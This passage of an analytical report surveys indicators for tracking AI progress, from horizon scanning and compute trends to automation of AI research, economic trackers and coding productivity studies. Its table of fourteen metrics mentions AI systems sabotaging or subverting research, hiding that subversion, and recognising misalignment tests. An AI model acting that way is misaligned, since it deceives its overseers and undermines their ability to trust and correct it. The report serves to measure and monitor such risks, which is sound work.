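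The yearly look-backs in later scans are weaker evidence. The look-back in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, by Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, sets out to summarise issues that the 2015 scan had correctly identified as growing, so it doesn't show how often the panel was wrong. It reports that electric cars far exceeded a projection that they might make up 2% of the world's passenger cars by 2020, because they made up about 5% of sales that year. As worded, this compares a share of all cars with a share of new cars, which can differ a lot because cars last for many years.

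The look-back at 2016 covers artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It describes a "rapid development" of this issue, but its evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species and process recordings. A prediction of better image recognition alone would have been just as right. When a scan names an issue, it needs to record what would count as success, because otherwise almost any later event could be counted as success.

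To find a proper hit rate for horizon scanning, we have to look to medicine. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) evaluates the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre's predictions of which new health technologies would have a large impact. The researchers assessed the predictions as they would a diagnostic test, comparing them with expert opinion three to five years later.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
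|---|---|---|
| High-impact technologies that the centre flagged (hit rate) | 71% | 36–92% |
| Other technologies that it correctly left unflagged | 73% | 64–80% |
| Flagged technologies that had a high impact | 14% | 6–30% |
| Unflagged technologies that had a low impact | 98% | 92–99% |

The false-alarm rate is 27%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 71/27, or about 2.6. The figures fit a sample of roughly 120 technologies, of which seven had a high impact. The centre would then have flagged about 35 and caught five of the seven. A flag raised the chance of high impact from about 6% to 14%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to about 2%.

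This is useful for triage, since examining 35 technologies is much easier than examining 120. It would be a poor basis for any expensive decision, because six of every seven flags were wrong. The researchers add that an early warning may help the health service control a technology's adoption and so reduce its impact, which would make a successful warning look like a false alarm. They also acknowledge that expert opinion is an imperfect standard.

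### Scanning with publication data

Expert panels are small and meet once a year, whereas a computer can go through millions of scientific papers every week. Each paper's record includes its date, title, abstract, authors and references. Software uses the references to link two papers when one cites the other, when both cite the same earlier work (*bibliographic coupling*), or when a later paper cites both (*co-citation*). A clustering algorithm then groups papers so that links are dense within each group and sparse between groups. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains a Map of Science built on this principle, with tens of thousands of clusters or more.

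There are two common ways to flag a subject as emerging. Burst detection, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg introduced in 2002, looks for a sustained rise in how often a term appears. In a simplified version, suppose a term normally appears in 10 papers a month, and in 20 a month during a burst. If a month brings *k* papers, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of a burst is

k × ln 2 − 10

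A month with 16 papers gives a burst score of about 1.1. Entering the burst state has a fixed penalty, say 4.6, so one such month is not enough. Three consecutive months with 16, 17 and 18 papers give a total of about 5.3, which exceeds the penalty, so the algorithm flags a burst. A higher penalty reduces false alarms but delays the signal.

The other approach forecasts which areas of research will grow. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE in the 2010s to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, used FUSE's accuracy benchmarks to test a composite indicator that predicts which research clusters will grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Across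 hundreds of thousands of forecasts, the indicator beat the benchmarks in six of nine major scientific fields and met them in 10 of 11 disciplines within computing.

This is a much bigger test than any panel has had, and it used the outcomes for all clusters, including those the method did not flag. But Murdick had managed FUSE, so the benchmarks were not independent of the study. The method also forecast the number of papers, which measures researchers' attention. A crowded subject may produce nothing of consequence, and an important paper may belong to a small or declining cluster. More fundamentally, the method forecasts growth in clusters that already exist, so it is good for noticing that a small field is about to become large but poor for noticing an idea that only a few people have had.

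### Why AI is a hard case for publication data

Citations lag publication because somebody has to read a paper, do some work, write it up and post it, and then a database has to index the result. Linking two papers by co-citation takes longest because a third paper has to cite both. Bibliographic coupling and text comparison work from the day of publication, so they suit a fast-moving field better, but they ignore what other researchers think of the paper.

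Most AI researchers post preprints, which are papers that have not been through peer review. Preprints appear sooner than journal articles but without the filter of review, and AI tools have made papers easier to write. In late 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because it was receiving too many, a large number of them written with AI. More papers on a subject may now mean only that writing has become easier. Analysts can partly correct for this by comparing each cluster's growth with that of its field. If a cluster doubles while the whole field grows by 60%, its relative growth is only 25%. This correction fails if AI-written papers are concentrated in fashionable subjects, which seems likely.

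Secrecy has the opposite effect and may be a bigger problem. Leading AI companies no longer publish many of the methods behind their best models, so papers on a technique may become rarer just as it becomes valuable. An analyst who saw the cluster shrink could easily conclude that the idea had failed. A drop in papers can be informative to somebody who knows what to expect, but an algorithm that flags only growth would miss it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. His inference depended on knowing that fission was important and that its leading researchers had not lost interest.

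### Language models as scanners

Language models could help with several of these problems by reading the text of papers instead of counting citations, grouping differently worded descriptions of one idea, and searching languages and disciplines that a panel of 26 people doesn't cover. But a model learns from existing text, so it will tend to suggest what many people have already written about, which a novelty rule like the conservationists' 55% threshold excludes. Giving a model recent documents to search should therefore work better than asking it what it expects to happen.

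Before the 2026 conservation scan's workshop, the organisers discovered that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the submissions. They examined these two more strictly than the others, and neither reached the final 15. This is almost no evidence against using AI this way, because two issues picked at random from the 88 would both have missed the final list about 69% of the time, and the extra scrutiny made the comparison unfair.

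Old scans aren't a fair test of a model trained on later text. Asked which issues from 2009 would become important, it would score well because its training data covers what happened next, including the concern about microplastics. Instructing it to ignore everything after 2009 doesn't reliably solve the problem. A fair test has to use issues whose outcomes are still unknown. It would mix the model's suggestions with those of human participants, hide their origin from the scorers, record in advance what would count as each issue emerging, and check the results several years later, including those for rejected issues.

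## Choosing indicators of AI capability and risk

Warning lists and horizon scans produce far more candidate indicators than anybody can monitor, so somebody has to choose among them. Warning analysts rate indicators on three qualities that also apply to AI: an indicator should be observable, diagnostic and early enough to act on. For AI, acting in time can require a warning years ahead. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a sign that appears one year before the danger comes too late for those practices.

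Three further conditions matter for AI. An indicator should keep the same meaning over time, which few benchmarks do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%, against about 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. A three-point gain was once a small improvement, but now it may be noise. An indicator should also be hard to game, because companies advertise their scores. Finally, it should be tied to a decision. Before paying to collect a number, people should be able to say what they would do differently if it doubled.

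Few candidates meet all six conditions. Benchmark scores are easy to see and often give early warning, but they lose their meaning as models improve. How a company divides its computing power is harder to fake, but outsiders can't see it, and Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute they use for initial training. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in is unmistakable but comes late. A usable set therefore combines indicators that have different weaknesses.

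### Canaries for human-level AI

Researchers who survey experts get dates for AI milestones, but they don't learn why the experts disagree or what to watch in the meantime. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed looking for milestones that make many later ones possible. They called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

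1. *Elicit milestones.* Organisers ask experts about what they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher can only guess at the path to human-level AI, but knows where today's methods fail. The organisers turn each of these limitations into a milestone.
2. *Map dependencies.* The experts draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A allows further progress on B. They argue over the map and vote if they can't agree.
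3. *Pick the canaries.* These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that offer the only route to something important.

Suppose experts draw such a map for AI systems that run their own research. "Remembering past work" has arrows to learning from failed experiments, keeping to a plan for months and taking over a colleague's project. "Recognising a surprising result" has only one arrow, to choosing new research questions, but it is the only milestone that leads there. Both are canaries, but counting arrows alone would identify only the first.

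Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They used Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields, and identified three candidates.

| Canary | What it was supposed to support | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
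| Representations that separate an input into discrete parts and can bind variables to values | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory | Models handle grammar and much of mathematics, but researchers dispute how far they rely on such representations |
| Flexible memory, for storing and reusing knowledge | Learning continually and revising old interpretations | Still largely missing in early 2026 |
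| Positing things that nobody can see, such as intentions | Reasoning about causes | Models discuss intentions and causes fluently, but there is no agreed pass mark |

Flexible memory has held up best because it has a fairly clear test, which is whether a system gets better at a job over several weeks without retraining. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) list the same memory gap among the most valuable things to track in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown's CSET. They write that current systems can use only what was in their training data or what somebody supplies for the task.

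The representations canary failed as a warning. Either models acquired these representations without anybody noticing when, or grammar and mathematics never depended on them. In both cases, people learned about the new abilities by seeing them directly. AI agents learned to break into companies' systems without triggering the flexible memory canary, so it may be a reasonable indicator of human-level AI but a poor one of cybersecurity risk.

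The map is a weak test of the method because Cremer and Whittlestone drew it by themselves and called it far from definitive. They argue that even an imperfect map is better than each scholar's private guess, and that false alarms do less harm than missed developments. They also warn that a good map of milestones could serve as a research plan and speed up the developments it was meant to help people anticipate.

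### Indicators matched to disputes

Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, started from the arguments between experts and asked what evidence would bear on each. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

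| Area | What to monitor | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorisation can't solve | Are current methods enough, or does AI need a new approach? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI systems largely do; their contribution to new research directions | Could AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, depth of adoption, national statistics | How fast will new capabilities change the economy? |
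| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs; whether capability keeps rising with compute | Will larger training runs bring diminishing returns? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests relevant to national security | When does knowledge become the ability to carry out an operation? |

Their assessments of where AI stands date from early 2026, and some are already out of date. They placed frontier models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, has declared that tier saturated. The assessments also described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own, a few months before the Hugging Face break-in.

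The FrontierMath result should change the views of anyone who predicted that current methods would fail on that benchmark, but it should have little effect on sceptics who expected high scores and doubt that they carry over to unfamiliar problems. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated imitation.

Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust different signals are. They give a high rating to trends in compute, capital investment and the shift of expert forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to the continued improvement of models with scale, and a low rating to predictions of specific dates or economic effects. The ratings cover a signal's consistency and independence, not its diagnosticity. Investment, for example, is a robust signal but does little to distinguish automation from assistance.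 The high rating for shifting forecasts also looks generous, since Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

They would use the indicators for regular reassessment, and warn against trip wires that set off automatic responses. They suggest reassessing when, for example, AI systems largely automate more than 50% of AI research.

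### What evidence about automated research has to distinguish

A rising share of automated research is compatible with very different futures. At the CSET workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that participants kept talking past each other because they had different models in mind:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and people drop out.
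- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but discoveries become too hard to find for progress to keep accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science and has a simple formula. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

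1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table shows the result when AI works 100 times as fast as people.

| Share of work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the tasks only doubles the pace, while automating the last tenth raises it from 9 times the original to 100 times. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that automating the final bottleneck could cause a dramatic acceleration but only a small change in the metrics. The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks and no shortage of computing power, and many sceptics would dispute the second assumption.

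All four models predict that AI's share of the work will rise for now, so a rise does little to show which model is right. Measured progress is a better indicator, because it should accelerate as the share grows in an explosion but not in a fizzle. If the pie is expanding, researchers should keep taking on new kinds of task, whereas under Amdahl's law the same few tasks should keep causing delays.

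Toner and colleagues doubt that even good data will settle disagreements about AI in advance, because each side can explain away the evidence. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could blame a lack of general intelligence, while others could blame poor software that somebody would soon fix. Evidence that both sides can explain equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it favours neither. Both sides would have to make predictions beforehand, for example by naming a research task that AI systems will still be unable to do in two years.

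The workshop also arranged research tasks on a ladder, rising from engineering to conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Full automation requires AI systems to reach the top rung, but evidence about that rung may arrive only shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI systems climb from one rung to the next. When they published in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs.

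### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Chan and colleagues also made the feasibility ratings.

| Metric | Feasibility | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | High | Tests are tidier than real research |
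| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Moderate | Results depend on the people's skill |
| Attempts to catch an AI system told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | It may never try this unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Models may recognise the test |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Gains may have causes other than AI's help |
| Staff surveys on productivity | High | People misjudge their own speed |
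| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Company priorities also change |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Reviewers may miss them |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Successful concealment looks like good behaviour |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Hiring may rise until automation is nearly complete |
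| Division of computing power between uses | Moderate to high | Customer demand also affects it |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Bigger training runs also raise it |
| Actions AI systems may take without approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

Reading indicators together reduces some of these weaknesses. A rise in computing's share of spending is ambiguous, but it points more clearly to automation if the company also uses more of its computing power to run AI agents for its own staff. Growing use of AI in major decisions is more worrying if defects are rising too. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, because the same total figure would indicate much more danger if automation sped up only capabilities research.

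Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI systems can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Those impressions can be wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers are probably better at reporting which tasks still need a person than at estimating how much time AI has saved them.

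### Two thresholds

Clymer and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop of 20 experts, who broadly agreed on two thresholds. A company crosses Threshold One when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. By then, it should understand every safety-relevant detail of how its AI systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing its computers.

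One threshold to watch for is the point at which a company would lose more research output by giving up AI than by laying off half its research staff. Nobody can observe this threshold directly, but a company could estimate it by withholding AI tools from randomly chosen teams. The threshold may come sooner than it sounds. Suppose research output is proportional to the number of staff raised to the power *a*, and AI multiplies output by *m*. Taking AI away loses a fraction 1 − 1/m of output, and laying off half the staff loses 1 − 1/2ᵃ, so the company crosses the threshold when *m* exceeds 2ᵃ. If output is proportional to staff, *a* is 1 and AI must double output. If a shortage of computing power limits research so that *a* is 0.5, a 41% improvement is enough.

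Threshold Two is much higher. AI agents cross it if they can rapidly improve, for example within a year, until they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to improve this much with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Before AI crosses this threshold, companies should be reporting catastrophic risks to their governments and protecting their software from well-resourced thieves. A company couldn't test for the threshold directly without starting the rapid improvement it fears. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross Threshold Two.

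They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also think automation is unlikely to surprise developers, because developers can monitor it as it grows. Outsiders are less able to monitor it, and Toner and colleagues consider it possible that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret.

### What the companies report

*Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's summary of an interview with Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that she would track the share of proposed code changes that AI systems both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, rather than the share of code that AI writes. A company has to measure this directly, because it can't be calculated from separate figures for writing and reviewing. If AI mostly wrote 80% of the changes and mostly reviewed 50%, the share in which it did both could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. A thousand trivial changes could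 also count for more than one important one, and the measure doesn't show who chose the project. Cotra therefore also wants to know how much high-level decision-making companies hand over to AI.

Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads comes closer to measuring this. Anthropic reported that the index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so people outside the company would need to re-rate a random sample to rule out inflated ratings. Even an accurate index would not measure how much AI speeds up research. Under Amdahl's law, handing over 26% of the work would speed up research by a factor of at most 1.35, and by less if people spend time supervising.

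Anthropic's safety policy has a separate test for acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that its threshold is based on compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Unlike the index, the test measures a result, and it belongs to a policy that is supposed to guide decisions. But someone has to choose how to measure progress, and the pace could double because the company bought more chips. The test is also slow. If Anthropic waited for a full year of doubled progress before declaring the threshold crossed, two years' worth would already have happened.

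OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. On the CSET ladder, this looks like progress on engineering and experiments, but it is little evidence about ideas or strategy. Meeting OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be much stronger evidence, depending on how the company defined success.

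Nobody can compare a share of work at Anthropic with a milestone at OpenAI, and each company chose when to publish. Cotra suggests that companies report their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies could then no longer wait for a flattering moment to report, and outsiders could learn about a model's abilities before its release.

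## Inputs, capabilities and economic effects as three kinds of measure

Measures of AI come from different stages of one process, in which developers build models, the models become more capable, and people use them. *Inputs* are what developers use to build AI systems: training compute, chips, capital spending, and the algorithms that determine how much capability each operation yields. *Capabilities* are what the systems can do in tests. *Effects* are what follows when people use the systems, such as adoption, revenue, productivity, employment and economic growth.

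Inputs usually move first, because a company has to pay for a data centre before it can train anything there. Test scores move when a model finishes training, though outsiders see them only at release. Adoption and revenue can rise within weeks of a release, since customers pay as soon as they start using a product. Productivity rises only once those customers have learned to use it well, and national growth rises only once many firms have done so. An earlier measure gives more lead time, but more can happen afterwards to prevent or delay the development people care about.

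### Why an input can grow while its meaning changes

Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. It also estimated from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware.

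Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of five times a year would have multiplied compute by about 56 over that period. GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. The best models were no longer the ones with the largest training runs.

In *pre-training*, a model learns from a huge body of text. In *post-training*, developers train it further, for example by rewarding good answers to problems. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for "reasoning models" then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could now spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and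 $2 million to post-train.

At the old ratio of post-training to pre-training compute, tripling post-training raises total training compute by only 2%. Epoch AI estimates that this tripling helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, which would nearly triple the total. Under pressure from competitors who were ahead at coding, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model rather than wait to do the same at the scale of GPT-4.5.

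A forecaster who expected ability to follow training compute would have predicted a weaker GPT-5 than OpenAI released. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines that wrongly took the small training run as evidence that scaling was dead. Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the last, it notes, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP to pre-train GPT-5. But final training runs are only part of what a company spends. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and OpenAI was increasing its research spending while its flagship's training run shrank.

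Developers can't keep scaling up post-training for long without large increases in total compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and each further tripling would add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but allowed that shortages of good data could prevent this. Anyone using compute as an indicator should follow total research compute and the split between pre-training and post-training, as well as the largest run. Even then, a model's training compute is hard to define, because a large model can generate training data for a small one, and there is no agreement on whether the large model's compute should count towards the small model's total.

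### Adoption and the national economy

The share of American firms reporting AI use in a US Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Among the worker surveys compared in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, one found that fewer people were using generative AI for work, while Gallup and another team found use still rising towards 50%. American firms expect to use AI about as much in future as they do now, whereas firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect to use it more.

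An adoption rate counts a firm that occasionally drafts emails with AI the same as one that has AI do most of its programming. It therefore doesn't measure growth in how heavily existing users rely on AI, which can be much faster than growth in adoption.

Broader effects should eventually appear in national statistics. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether an "economic singularity" was approaching, in which improvements in AI and information technology would feed on one another until growth rose rapidly. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise with the Transformation Tracker, which the lab launched in June 2026 under the name Takeoff Tracker.

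The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It dropped a test of how easily capital can replace labour, and one of productivity gains that national accounts miss, because both are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected this to rise, but the lab argues that it would eventually fall if each machine produced more and more. Adding series on growth, interest rates, supply chains and energy brought the total to twelve. These are the readings of 1 July 2026:

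| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) and in energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain |
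| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and its method gives reason for caution about even the two strong readings. For each indicator, it fits a model to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what the series might have done since. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. If nothing had changed, about a fifth of the series, or two or three of the twelve, would fall into one of these two categories by chance, compared with the six that do in the tracker.

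But the lab deliberately centres its simulations on each indicator's fitted level in 2010 and does not extend the earlier trend, so that a trend that persists counts as evidence. A share that has been climbing since the 1990s can therefore register as strong evidence by continuing to climb, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend. We would expect such trends to continue whether or not AI was transforming the economy, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. A break in productivity growth would be much more diagnostic, and the lab finds none.

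Most of these indicators lag AI capabilities because the lab chose direct measures of economic impact over speculative early ones. Interest rates are a partial exception because they can rise before any extra growth arrives. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher return. The current mild reading could reflect such expectations, but government borrowing and inflation policy also affect interest rates.

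### AI coding, from compute to downloads

Programmers adopted AI early, and their work leaves records at every stage. A programmer writes lines of code and groups related changes into a *commit*. The programmer then opens a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review a set of changes and merge them into the project. The team later packages a *release* for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, since developers in the same year might have been using AI unobserved, and compared how the two groups' output changed. People often try a new tool when they are about to work hard, so the researchers ran the same test on two non-AI products. A paid GitHub subscription had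 no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23% rise. Coding agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%.

The table shows the effect of those agents 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, then changes in app stores and the national economy. The lags are rough estimates based on the dates in the studies.

| Stage | Change | Approximate lag |
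|---|---|---|
| Test scores | GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding with less training compute | 11 months from the new training methods to GPT-5 |
| Lines of code | +741% | Weeks after adoption |
| Commits | +109% | Weeks after adoption |
| Pull requests | +65% | Weeks to months |
| Releases | +20% | Builds gradually over about 30 weeks |
| New iPhone apps | From 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 | A few months after coding agents spread in early 2025 |
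| Downloads and ratings of new apps | No increase | More than a year, if an increase comes |
| National productivity growth | No break | Unknown |

The largest loss comes early, between lines and commits, and some of it may be an illusion because AI agents write wordier code. Wordiness can't explain why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort into the next, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

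(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The researchers chose the constants to fit data on autocomplete, an earlier tool that only suggests code as the programmer types. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 and the formula predicts 54% more files changed, close to the observed 51%. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9% more releases, against an observed 10%. The model has two constants and five results to match, so the fit is only moderate support for it. The fitted formula allows at most 59% more output at the next stage, however much code AI writes. Replacing its 3s with 1s turns it into Amdahl's law, which would allow up to four times the output there.

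Agents did better at the middle stages than this model predicts, probably because they do more than write code. Some now open pull requests themselves, so the human bottleneck may be moving towards release.

The middle of the chain can take months, as one company's experience shows. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business-software firm told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and the firm gave them AI tools with no spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, reaching the target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose about twentyfold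 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, an increase that a yes-or-no adoption survey would have missed.

The doubling overstates what AI caused, because the whole company was changing at the same time. Comparing developers within the same month, He and colleagues put the gain at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods found gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The work also shifted to reviewers, whose load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. Merged changes were not reversed more often, but that measure misses many defects.

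This organisation is atypical. AI wrote about 90% of its pull requests by the end, whereas Bodkin and colleagues found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in the public AI projects of 224 organisations, a figure that misses AI help that leaves no trace. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States. They estimate in their dataset's description that this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

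Randomised trials avoid the problem that keen or busy developers adopt AI first, but AI has made them harder to run. METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers by 19%, allowed or banned AI for each task at random. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original group and 4% less for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include no effect. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they wanted AI for. METR therefore considers the results probably a lower bound on the speed-up and very weak evidence of its size. This kind of trial will miss more of AI's effect as AI becomes more useful.

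### Late effects or overstated tests

Scores on coding tests have risen much faster than the amount of software people use. One explanation is that the effects take time. He and colleagues note that companies' computer purchases from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work and trained staff. Software firms may likewise need new ways to review and release code. App buyers have limited attention and take time to discover new products, so downloads could rise later.

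The other explanation is that tests overstate ability. METR (2026) raises the concern that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score and so exaggerate what models do in ordinary work. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that adoption raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, where programmers have to understand years of accumulated decisions. The increase in apps that hardly anybody downloads also fits, since an AI system that can produce a working app may still be poor at producing one worth having.

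Companies could test these explanations by keeping some randomly chosen teams on one model for two years while other teams upgrade, and counting the finished software that customers use. If effects are merely late, the teams with the old model should keep gaining as they reorganise. If the tests overstated what the model could do, those teams should level off, because practice can't supply an ability the model lacks. They could also level off because people had become the bottleneck, so the companies would need to record whether finished changes were waiting for review or failing it.

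The nearest existing evidence is mixed on whether the growing gains from AI coding tools come from better models or from practice. Early users of Claude Code increased their output sharply when a better model, Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same through 2022, made no further gains after the initial jump. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the growing effect of agents. Another study, by He and colleagues, found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, but it could not separate practice from better models. When the study tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, that effect appeared as large as the effects of real releases.

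## How public trackers turn test results into trend lines

Most people who follow AI look at a handful of charts rather than individual test results. To make such a chart, an organisation reduces thousands of test runs to one number per model and draws a line through the numbers. The best-known chart comes from METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person non-profit in Berkeley, California, funded mostly by private philanthropies and free computing credits from AI companies. Investors and researchers study its chart for signs that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

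### METR's time horizon, step by step

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's procedure has five steps:

1. *Time people.* METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours count as 2 hours. If it has no successful times, a researcher estimates the length.
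2. *Run the model.* The model attempts each task about six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and every run ends up as a pass or a fail.
3. *Fit a curve.* METR finds the curve that best predicts the model's passes and fails from the length of the tasks.
4. *Read off the horizon.* The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
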